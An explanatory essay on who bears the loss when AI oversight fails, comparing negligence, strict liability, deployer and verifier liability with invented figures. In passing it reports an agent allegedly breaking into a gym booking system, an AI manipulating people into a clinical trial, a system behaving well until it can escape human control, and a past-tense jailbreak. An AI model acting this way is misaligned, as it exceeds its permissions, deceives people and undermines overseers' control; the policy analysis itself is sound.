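# Who pays when AI safety oversight fails: the liability of developers, verifiers and investors, and what is left to the public

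## Who can lose, and who can be made to pay

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone, empties a bank account or disables a hospital's computers, liability rules decide which companies must compensate the victims. The victims bear any loss that nobody else has to pay for. Most of these rules belong to tort law, which lets someone who has been harmed sue whoever caused the harm, even if the two had no prior dealings, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. The law differs between American states and between member states of the European Union.

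In October 2026 the White House wanted to use lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legal experts doubted that US law covers rogue agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and go beyond what anyone asked of them. How well lawsuits can take the place of regulation depends heavily on who can sue whom, for how much, and whether the defendant has the money to pay.

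Several businesses are usually involved when a model harms someone. A developer trains the model and decides whether to release it. A deployer builds the model into a product or uses it. A verifier is an outside auditor, evaluator or certifier that checks the developer's safety work. Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case in which a man left it to his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservations and took another customer's spot. Even for a loss this small, the developer, the cloud company hosting the model, the business that customised the agent and the user who gave the order could all share responsibility.

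### One dollar of loss

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a larger, hypothetical accident. To test a new model's abilities, a developer's researchers prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines around the world. If one of those machines belongs to a dentist, we can trace who ends up paying for one dollar of her losses.

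The injured person, meaning anyone who suffers damage to property or to the body, bears the loss first. If she has insurance, her insurer pays and usually takes over her right to sue. If she has none, she bears the loss until she wins or settles a claim, and many uninsured people never do. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A claim that does go to court can take years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment.

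Suppose she wins, and the developer owes her the dollar. The developer's liability insurer pays, up to the limit of the policy. Mainstream tort theory, as Geistfeld describes it in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, relies on this insurance to compensate victims fairly and efficiently. The insurer may recover part of what it paid by charging other customers more.

The developer pays out of its own assets for any damage above the policy's limit, or for an accident the policy excludes. Shareholders bear this loss first, because they own whatever remains after the company has paid its debts. If the claims exceed the shareholders' stake, the company is insolvent and its lenders start to lose money too. Lenders with collateral are usually repaid from it first, and the dentist shares what is left with the unsecured lenders. She bears any part of her loss that the company cannot pay,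 except where the state covers repairs, medical treatment or disaster relief at taxpayers' expense.

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets and too little insurance to pay the damages it could owe. The nuclear industry has faced a version of this problem since 1957, when the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act caps liability for a reactor accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but somebody still has to bear any harm above it.

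### Public losses and investor losses

A public loss is harm to people outside the company that nobody compensates, or that the state pays for. An investor loss is the fall in value of a company's shares or debt after a failure or its disclosure. When the developer compensates the dentist from its own funds, each dollar it pays her turns a dollar of public loss into investor loss. Tougher liability therefore protects the public partly at the investors' expense, as intended.

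Investors' losses and the harm to outsiders can also move independently. A developer's shares may fall because customers leave or a release is delayed, even though nobody outside the company is harmed. Conversely, harm that nobody traces to a company costs its investors nothing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims bear the psychological and social harm.

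The public can bear a loss even when the company that caused it has enough money to pay. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan considers an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. The consumer has lost money but has suffered no physical injury or property damage, and American negligence law protects people from purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Under current law, nobody owes the consumer anything. Ramakrishnan calls this the remedial black-hole problem.

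An investor's position also differs from the dentist's, because the investor chose the company and would have shared in its profits. The investor may fairly complain of not having known about the risk, and shareholders have their own claims against companies that misled them.

### What makes a loss preventable

An oversight failure is harm that testing, monitoring or review available at reasonable cost would have prevented. The term excludes accidents that would happen even under the best oversight anyone could reasonably provide.

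The classic illustration of "reasonable cost" is a 1932 case in which an American court found that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the care its owners owed, although tugs commonly went without one. As Kierans and colleagues recount, the court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost for lack of one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the general test as P × L > B and notes that scholars dispute it. P is the probability of the harm, L is its size, and B is usually read as the burden of the precaution. Lawyers call this the Hand formula, after Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, who put it into algebra in 1947. Since few precautions remove a risk altogether, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

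The test is harder to apply to AI than to radios because developers cannot check for every failure. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety training. So an accident does not by itself prove an oversight failure. Hindsight can make a harm look easier to predict than it was, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also warns against presuming that developers can accurately predict their models' benefits while their lawyers argue that the harms were impossible to predict.

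Courts may also recognise fewer preventable losses than an economist would. According to an essay in the magazine Noema, developers are liable only if they skip well-established precautions that the injured person can prove would have prevented the injury. A company that does all the standard testing would probably owe nothing when a user jailbreaks its model (gets around the safeguards) to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Under the tugboat ruling, a court could still find the whole industry careless, but it would not have to, and the injured person would still need to show what a better-run industry would have done.

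### The rules that move a loss

Under negligence law, a party is liable only for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a developer would be negligent if it released a model without the ordinary checks on whether it helps people make malware, and a criminal then used the model to wreck a firm's computers. In Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

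Strict liability makes a party liable for harm it causes, however careful it was. The developer of the escaped worm would have to pay the dentist even if it had used the best containment available. Courts already impose strict liability on people who keep wild animals or store explosives in populated areas, but they are reluctant to extend it to other activities. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to extend it to AI, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

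Product liability covers injury and property damage from defective products, as Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* explains. For example, the maker of a home robot might owe damages if the robot injured a sleeping dog that its vision software mistook for a cushion. Liability is strict for manufacturing defects, where an individual item is made incorrectly. For a bad design or a missing warning, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a drift back towards negligence, with the injured person having to point to a reasonable alternative design or show that the warning was inadequate. Most complaints about a model would presumably concern its design. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product, according to Ramakrishnan.

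Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that one rule should govern all AI harms. They would apply negligence to some, and product liability, strict liability or new legislation to others.

Under any of these rules, the injured person must also prove causation, a sufficiently direct link between what the defendant did and the harm. If a fraudster would have sent equally convincing emails without a chatbot's help, the chatbot's developer did not cause the victim's loss. Misuse by a third party can also break the link, but generally only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have publicly acknowledged that people may misuse their models, and van der Merwe and colleagues think this will make misuse easier to call foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow developers to use third-party misuse as a defence only when the misuse involved a sophisticated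 jailbreak, so that they could not build weak safeguards and then blame the people who bypassed them.

Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because a harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, especially while companies keep much of their risk management private. Responsibility is also spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users, and the growing use of agents with little human oversight adds to the uncertainty.

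When several parties are responsible for an injury, the law has to decide how much each one owes. Under proportionate liability, each owes only its own share. Under joint liability, each owes the injured person the whole amount and has to recover the other shares itself. A crash in Florida shows how much this choice can affect what each party owes. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system when he bent down to look for his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. He hit a parked car and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

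A jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share was $42.6 million. If the court had applied joint liability, the plaintiffs could have pursued Tesla for the full $129 million, less whatever McGee had already paid them in settlement, and Tesla would have had to try to recover McGee's share from him. The difference matters most when one of the responsible parties cannot pay, because proportionate liability leaves the injured person to bear the missing share, while joint liability shifts it to a defendant who can pay.

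The $42.6 million is compensatory damages, which make up for the harm. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). In November Tesla was asking the Eleventh Circuit to throw it out, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026).

Limited liability protects a company's shareholders, who can lose their investment but owe nothing more. Someone who bought $1,000 of shares in a developer can lose at most $1,000, even if its model does billions of dollars of damage that the company cannot pay for.

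Businesses can agree by contract which of them will bear a loss. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover another's losses, as when a bank that uses a developer's agent agrees to reimburse the developer for any damages the bank's customers win from it. Terms of service can also shift responsibility to customers. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The legal scholar Tschider lists contractual limits like these among the factors that distance AI companies from the harm they cause. But such terms generally bind only the parties who agreed to them. The dentist signed nothing, so she can still sue the developer, and an indemnity then helps the developer only if the customer who gave it has the money to pay.

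### An invented developer

The following invented example uses round figures to compare liability rules. The figures do not describe a real company or estimate a real risk.

| Input | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money the developer has available to pay claims | $50 billion |
| Harm to outsiders if the accident happens | $400 billion |
| Chance of the accident in a year | 2% |
| Chance if the developer spends $1 billion more on oversight | 1% |

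Without the extra oversight, the expected harm for the year is 2% of $400 billion, or $8 billion. With it, the expected harm falls to 1%, or $4 billion. Spending $1 billion therefore reduces expected harm by $4 billion, which easily passes the Hand formula. Society should want that spending, but a developer with only $50 billion to lose may still decide against it.

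## Economic models of the developer's liability

Economists have studied choices like this developer's since the early 1970s, and Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, surveys the model they use. A company spends an amount x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) that it causes an accident, although each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before. An accident does harm H to strangers. Society bears both the cost of the care and the expected harm, so the efficient level of care is the x that minimises

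x + p(x)H.

The hypothetical developer can choose between only two levels of oversight. The extra oversight costs $1 billion, but it cuts the total cost, including that $1 billion, from $8 billion a year to $5 billion, so buying it is efficient.

### When the developer can pay

Suppose first that the developer could pay any judgment in full. Under strict liability, it pays for its own care and for all the harm, so its costs match society's and it chooses the oversight. It makes the same choice under negligence if courts treat the extra oversight as reasonable care. A developer that provides the oversight spends $1 billion and owes nothing if an accident still happens, while one that skips it can expect to pay $8 billion in damages. Shavell credits Brown with proving in 1973 that both rules lead to efficient care in this simple case. However, the $4 billion of expected harm that remains despite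 the oversight falls on the developer and its investors under strict liability, and on the public under negligence.

Negligence is also harder for courts to apply. Under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it has to work out how much care would have been efficient and how much the developer took. Some kinds of care leave no evidence, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror (Shavell's example) or, in an AI company, perhaps how hard the engineers look into an odd test result. A court cannot include such care in its standard, so negligence gives the developer no reason to take it. Strict liability does, because every accident the developer avoids saves it money.

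Courts may also set the wrong standard of care. If developers can predict that the standard will be too low, they do only what it requires. When they are unsure what a court will decide, they tend to take more care than is efficient, because a little extra spending is cheap protection against a mistaken verdict.

Strict liability and negligence also differ in how much of a risky activity they lead companies to undertake, as Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose the developer could release another model with the same costs and risks, and expects it to bring in $3 billion. Under negligence, the developer's only cost is the $1 billion of oversight, so it releases the model. The full cost, including the expected harm, is $5 billion, so the release leaves society $2 billion worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would face the full cost and would not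 release the model. In general, a company repeats a risky activity until the benefit of doing it once more equals the cost to the company, which is x + p(x)H under strict liability and only x under negligence.

In his Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that courts would find a developer careless for deciding to train and release a poorly understood model, though in theory they could. He compares this to road accidents, where courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or should have made the trip at all.

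### When the harm exceeds the developer's money

The developer in the example has only $50 billion available. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how limited assets change an injurer's choice. An injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because it can't lose more than it has. Under strict liability, the developer therefore expects to lose $1 billion (2% of $50 billion) without the extra oversight and $0.5 billion (1%) with it. The oversight costs $1 billion but reduces the developer's expected loss by only $0.5 billion, so the developer does not buy it. If the accident happens, outsiders are left with $350 billion in uncompensated losses.

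Oversight pays for itself for the developer only if the money available to pay claims is at least the cost of the oversight divided by the reduction in the probability of an accident. Here that is $1 billion divided by 1%, or $100 billion. The threshold does not depend on the damage, H, so it is the same whether the accident would do $400 billion of damage or $4 trillion.

Negligence works somewhat better here, if courts can observe how much care the developer took. A developer that takes reasonable care escapes liability, whereas under strict liability it would only halve its chance of having to pay. The oversight therefore saves it the full 2% of what it has to lose. For a developer with $50 billion, that is $1 billion, so it just breaks even.

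| Rule and money available | Expected yearly cost without the extra oversight | Expected yearly cost with it | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, can pay in full | $8 billion | $5 billion | Spends |
| Negligence, can pay in full | $8 billion | $1 billion | Spends |
| Strict liability, $50 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Does not spend |
| Negligence, $50 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Indifferent |

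Shavell's model treats care as effort that does not use up the injurer's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that when care does cost money, injurers take more care under strict liability than under negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. This makes little difference to the two-level choice here. If the $1 billion comes out of the funds that victims could claim, the threshold under strict liability falls to $99 billion, while the threshold under negligence stays at $50 billion.

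A judgment-proof company also engages in too much dangerous activity. Without the oversight, this developer's operations cause $8 billion of expected harm a year, but it expects to pay only $1 billion of that. It will keep operating as long as the operations earn it more than $1 billion a year.

Shavell considered the possible remedies and found none of them perfect. The state could require a minimum level of assets, which here would be $100 billion. That would exclude smaller companies able to pay for the harm they can be expected to cause. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also stresses this drawback. Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can observe how careful they are. Courts could extend liability to others who have money and some control over the company, such as a parent corporation. The state could also require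 the oversight directly. This ensures proper care if regulators know what to require, but a company that complies still does not pay for the harm that remains. The threat of prison may influence managers whose company has nothing left to lose, though imprisonment is costly for society.

### Strict liability and damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, so that strict liability would apply under existing law. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts look at how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and whether it is common in the community. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, partly because so few companies develop it. However, courts typically refuse to apply strict liability to the maker of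 a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's control. This would probably matter most for developers that publish their models for anyone to download, since a model that runs on the developer's own servers has arguably never left the developer's control.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, rejects the requirement that an activity be uncommon for strict liability to apply. The accident model supports him, because a negligence rule leads to too much activity on account of the harm that remains after everyone has taken reasonable care, and a common activity can leave as much of that harm as a rare one.

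Strict liability would give developers a reason to take precautions that courts cannot observe, and to hold back releases whose risks outweigh their benefits. It would do nothing about the missing $350 billion. On its own it could even make this developer less careful, since the money needed to make the oversight worthwhile rises from $50 billion to $100 billion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that ordinary damages fail at this scale because most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes charging for that harm in smaller cases that do reach court.

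Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. When it cannot recruit enough people honestly, it manipulates them into taking part, and some of them fall seriously ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have done far greater harm. Weil calls such a case a near miss. He would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk that the developer and the drug company took when they trained and deployed the system.

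Suppose that the invented developer has ten near misses for every catastrophe, and that the extra oversight halves the chance of both. The court spreads the unpaid $350 billion over the ten near misses and charges $35 billion in punitive damages for each, which the developer can pay. The oversight cuts the chance of a near miss from 20% to 10% a year, so it saves the developer $3.5 billion in expected punitive damages on top of the $0.5 billion it saved before. Spending $1 billion on oversight now saves the developer an expected $4 billion, the same amount it saves society.

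The scheme weakens as near misses become rarer. If there were only one for every catastrophe, the proper charge would be $350 billion, which the developer could not pay, just as it could not pay for the catastrophe. It would lose at most $50 billion each time, and the oversight would save it $1 billion in total, exactly what the oversight costs. Weil writes that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but are unlikely to prevent the most extreme harms if there are only ten. He also observes that a system with more awareness of its situation might behave well until it could escape human control. The systems that worry him most may therefore produce the fewest near misses.

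Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil answers that courts should award these punitive damages only where the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. This makes sense in principle but would be hard for a jury to apply. The jury would have to decide which precaution was most cost-effective, whether it would have helped against a disaster that has never happened, and how likely that disaster was. If it estimated the risk in the example at a tenth of its true level, it would charge the developer $3.5 billion per near miss. Oversight would then save the developer only $0.85 billion, and the developer would go back to skipping it. Weil accepts that courts would need better methods of estimating these risks. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic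 AI Risk* (2026), his framework also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Making rivals share the bill

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that if one frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for it in full, all the others would have to cover the rest. Friedman took the idea from the associations that pay policyholders when an American insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might use its computing power and its revenue from AI products.

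In the example, seven rivals with $50 billion each could just cover the $350 billion. Outsiders would receive full compensation, but every company in the industry would have spent all it had. Investors would bear the loss instead of the public, and most of it would fall on shareholders of companies that had no part in the accident. A larger disaster would cost more than the whole industry could cover. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

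The effect on care is indirect. The developer that causes the accident still loses at most $50 billion, so it still has no reason of its own to buy the oversight. Its seven rivals do, because together they would expect to pay 2% of $350 billion, or $7 billion a year, and the oversight would cut that to $3.5 billion. They would gain even if they covered the $1 billion cost of the developer's oversight. But each would save only $0.5 billion, so none would pay alone, and they would have to agree on how to split the cost.

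Friedman expects AI developers to manage to cooperate despite competing. Many of the largest US law firms compete fiercely and still insure one another through mutual companies, and he thinks AI developers might likewise share safety techniques or monitor each other's work. But they would have to show rivals how they test unreleased models, which they may be reluctant to do. The proposed formula is also weak because it relies on computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size better than its carelessness. A large developer that doubled its spending on oversight might see no reduction in its share.

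### Regulation and the fear of slower innovation

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They note that a company can pay only what its resources allow, and that judges sometimes restrict damages because "enormous" liability seems unfair. Tort law also does little about harms such as election interference, where it is hard to point to a concrete injury. They still want tort law alongside regulation because courts can respond to cases that regulators did not foresee, an industry may find many courts harder to influence than one agency, and the threat of a lawsuit can push a company to do more than the rules require.

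Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should come first because it deals directly with the central policy problem. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, compared liability to a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for the damage and lets them find the cheapest way to reduce it. Regulators have to decide in advance how serious a risk is and which precautions work, both of which are disputed. Liability, by contrast, costs a company little if the feared harm never occurs.

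Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, uses four considerations to choose between liability and regulation: whether injurers can pay, who knows more about the risk, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers generally know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. But they cannot pay for a catastrophe, and some victims never find out whom to sue, which favours regulation. Weil concedes much of this. He thinks other policies would have to deal with election interference, and if near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider having a regulator approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. On catastrophes, at least, supporters of liability and supporters of regulation are closer than the title of his reply suggests.

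In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball objects to broad tort liability itself, arguing that American innovation has often depended on limits to liability. His examples are Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile-phone towers and internet communications. Software companies have had similar freedom in practice because they disclaim liability in their terms of service, and Ball fears that lawsuits could halt their growth. His examples cannot establish how much innovation would have happened without limits on liability.

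Weil answers that liability slows a developer down only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want it to slow down. In the accident model, this is correct if the developer receives all the benefits of a release, but often it will receive only some of them. Suppose a release has a full cost of $5 billion, earns the developer $3 billion and brings $4 billion of benefits to people who pay nothing for them. The total benefits of $7 billion exceed the cost, but under strict liability the developer would bear the whole cost and earn only $3 billion, so it would not release the model. Weil also admits that developers might move to countries with weaker rules.

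Ball would accept a safe harbour that protects any company meeting a regulator's standards or the industry's best practices. Under Shavell's model, developers would then do only what the standard required, even if it was too low. Weil and Arnold similarly argue that a safe harbour in return for light measures such as transparency would greatly weaken the incentive to take precautions that aren't required.

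Ball has a more unusual idea, in which AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use, dividing the risk between developer and customer. Developers that took part would get a shield against tort claims. One reader replied that this misses the central question of what a careless developer owes an injured stranger with whom it has no contract. Ball's contracts could include compensation for strangers, but strangers would not take part in the negotiation. Weil and Arnold would give companies wide freedom to divide liability by contract, except where a third party is hurt.

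Ball, who does not claim that contracts would cover catastrophes, believes that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. If he is right, the problem is more fundamental than the $100 billion threshold, because the whole model assumes that companies respond to expected losses.

### Developers or deployers

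In the models discussed so far, only the developer is liable. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask when the law should make the deployer liable instead. The deployer in their theoretical model is a professional, such as a doctor choosing between an established drug and surgery that could harm the patient. She can buy advice from an AI system, but the system is sometimes unreliable, and its advice is then no better than a coin toss. She can pay to check the advice, but a check catches only some false answers. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but the deployer cannot see whether it has done so.

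If the doctor is liable, she checks when checking is worthwhile and chooses surgery only when the evidence justifies it. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it owes nothing for errors and cannot charge more for an improvement that customers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but the doctor may stop checking because someone else will pay for her mistakes. A doctor who fears that a bad outcome will hurt her reputation, and knows she will not bother to check, may avoid the AI and choose the safe option too often.

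De Chiara and colleagues find that deployer liability can be the better rule only when it leads the deployer to check the system and the checking is worth its cost. In their numerical example, where the deployer is a doctor, deployer liability can be better by the formulas if the system starts out reliable between roughly 14% and 65% of the time. With a less reliable system, the doctor would not buy its advice under either rule. With a more reliable one, the developer's investment is worth more than the doctor's checking. The best rule may therefore shift from deployer liability to developer liability as the technology improves. In the model, developer liability is always better for activities safe enough to be worth doing without advice.

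If the doctor becomes better at catching errors, a liable developer expects to pay less often and may invest too little in reliability. Splitting the liability gives each side part of the right incentive. The law could also make the doctor liable unless she checked, and the developer liable if she did. With this option available, plain deployer liability is best in few situations. But the rule leads to too much checking, and the doctor would need to prove that she checked and sometimes what she found.

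De Chiara and colleagues assume in their model that whoever is liable can pay. A small clinic or law firm may be unable to pay damages that a large developer could. They cite earlier work by Hay and Spier finding that it can make sense to charge the manufacturer for whatever the user cannot cover. De Chiara and colleagues' case for developer liability also depends on the developer's investment being hidden. If customers could observe how reliable the system was, making the deployer liable would lead both developer and deployer to make efficient choices, because the developer could charge more for a better system.

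## Legal and economic models of the verifier's liability

If a developer has too little to lose, lawmakers can put pressure on a gatekeeper, a third party that can stop misconduct by refusing an approval others rely on. Auditors play this role for company accounts, and verifiers could play it for AI models. A gatekeeper earns only a fee, so it usually gains less from misconduct than its client does, and a smaller threat may be enough to keep it honest.

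Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, set four conditions for making gatekeepers liable:

- Penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter serious misconduct.
- Gatekeepers have too little private incentive, such as concern for their reputation, to stop it anyway.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer would prefer a more lenient competitor or nobody at all.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

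Penalties alone would not deter the hypothetical developer, which could cause $400 billion of harm but has only $50 billion to pay for it. The bigger obstacle is reliability, because a developer can replace a strict verifier or release the model without one. American law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers generally choose whether to invite outside evaluators and strongly influence the terms. Unless a law or a major customer requires a verifier's approval, making verifiers liable might only lead them to turn down the most dangerous models.

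### What the verifier stands to lose

Suppose a verifier with $100 million in assets examines the invented developer's model. A more thorough check would cost it $5 million and cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1% if the developer acted on the findings. That would reduce expected harm by $4 billion, or 800 times the cost of the check. But even under strict liability the verifier can lose only its $100 million, so the check saves it an expected $1 million (1% of $100 million). It has no financial reason to do the check unless at least $500 million is available to pay claims against it, because 1% of $500 million is the $5 million the check costs.

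| Money behind the verifier | Expected yearly cost without the thorough check | Expected yearly cost with it | Verifier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 million | $6 million | Skips it |
| $500 million | $10 million | $10 million | Indifferent |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $15 million | Does it |

A negligence rule could halve the threshold from $500 million to $250 million, as it did for the developer. But the threshold would return to $500 million if courts excused a careless verifier whenever the accident would have happened even with careful verification.

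The extra money could come from the verifier's own capital, a parent company, a bond or insurance priced according to how careful the verifier is. Whatever its source, victims would receive little of what they were owed, since $500 million is about 0.14% of the $350 billion the developer leaves unpaid. The main reason to make verifiers liable for catastrophes is to prevent them.

The developer has a much larger stake in the check. If it is strictly liable, halving the risk saves it an expected $500 million a year, so it should be willing to pay $5 million. But it may be unable to tell a thorough check from a superficial one. It may also prefer not to know about a problem if a bad result would delay a release at a cost of more than $500 million. A developer that only needs a certificate to show customers will look for a cheap one. A verifier with $500 million at risk has to charge at least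 $10 million to cover the costs in the table, while one with $100 million at risk can skip the thorough check and charge $2 million.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similar result for companies that check the work of their own AI agents. In their model, each company bears a fraction θ of the loss that its unchecked work causes society. It adds checks until the last dollar spent saves it one dollar. If θ is a quarter, it stops when another dollar of checking would still save society $4. Companies therefore check too little whenever θ is below 1, and checking falls to zero as θ does. The hypothetical verifier would bear $100 million of a $400 billion loss, so its θ is 0.00025.

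Catalini and colleagues only sketch this part of their model, which does not include outside verifiers. It also combines two problems in θ: liability is weak, and some of the benefit of checking goes to competitors, who learn from tools and precedents they did not pay for. Making firms fully liable for their own accidents would not correct the second problem, which is one reason the paper also proposes that governments treat verification infrastructure as a public good.

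### Stricter liability with a cap

The law professors Frank Partnoy and John Coffee, writing about securities fraud, proposed ways to make gatekeepers more careful without exposing them to unlimited claims. Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, would make a gatekeeper pay a fixed percentage of whatever its client had to pay defrauded investors, even if the gatekeeper had been careful. The two companies would agree on the percentage beforehand and disclose it. Coffee (2004), in *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform*, would also make the gatekeeper a kind of insurer, but would cap its liability at a multiple of the highest annual revenue it had recently earned from the client.

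Coffee and Partnoy disagreed about what the cap on an auditor's liability should depend on. Coffee worried that paying even a small percentage of an enormous loss could bankrupt an auditor, in an industry with only a few large firms. In a 2004 reply, Partnoy defended basing the cap on a share of the damages.

In the invented example, Partnoy's rule gives the verifier enough incentive to do the check at a rate of 1%. The developer would pay out its whole $50 billion, and 1% of that is $500 million, exactly the amount needed. Under Coffee's rule, the incentive depends on the verifier's fee. With a multiple of ten, a verifier that earned $10 million a year from the developer would risk only $100 million, and it would need to earn $50 million a year to risk enough. A cap based on fees also lets a verifier reduce its exposure by charging less, which is a problem when cheap verifiers are already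 a concern. But Partnoy's rule would not help either if the verifier owed $500 million and had only $100 million. Both proposals need a requirement that the verifier be able to pay up to the cap.

### Careless auditors and people who lose money

Existing American law is much more lenient toward auditors than either proposal. In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Company certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern, a rubber importer, and supplied 32 copies for the company to show to lenders and others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company that had relied on the certificate when lending to Stern, sued the accountants.

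In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that Touche, an accounting firm, did not owe Ultramares damages for carelessness, because the two had no contract or comparably close relationship. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Auditors could still be liable to strangers for fraud, including certifying accounts they did not genuinely believe to be accurate.

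The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, is somewhat more generous. Under section 552, a careless auditor is liable to a limited group of people if it meant to guide them or knew that its client would pass the information on to them. They can claim only for losses in the transaction the auditor had in mind, or one much like it. If the auditor had a public duty to provide the information, the group widens to include everyone the duty was meant to protect. A law that required AI audits could therefore increase verifiers' liability even if it didn't mention damages.

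California's Supreme Court largely adopted section 552 in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). The plaintiffs had invested in Osborne Computer, which went bankrupt after Arthur Young gave its accounts a clean audit opinion. The court allowed only the client to sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. Others could sue for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a false statement made without reasonable grounds for believing it, if they fell within the group that section 552 protects. The court reasoned that the client prepares the accounts and the auditor has only a secondary role, so wider liability could be out of proportion to the auditor's fault. It added that sophisticated investors can protect themselves by contract or pay for their own investigation.

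### Certifiers whose mistakes cause injury

People who suffer physical harm have a better chance. Section 324A of the same Restatement covers anyone who agrees to provide a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect other people or their property. If the provider's carelessness causes physical harm, the injured person can sue without having a contract with the provider. They must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the provider had taken over a duty its client owed to them, or that someone relied on the service.

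In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a shopper sue a magazine publisher for negligent misrepresentation over shoes it had endorsed but neither made nor sold. Zayda Hanberry had slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping*'s seal of approval. The court allowed the claim because Hearst, which published the magazine, had endorsed the shoes for its own commercial benefit and implied that it had examined them. The court did not decide whether Hearst had been careless, and it refused to let her claim under strict liability.

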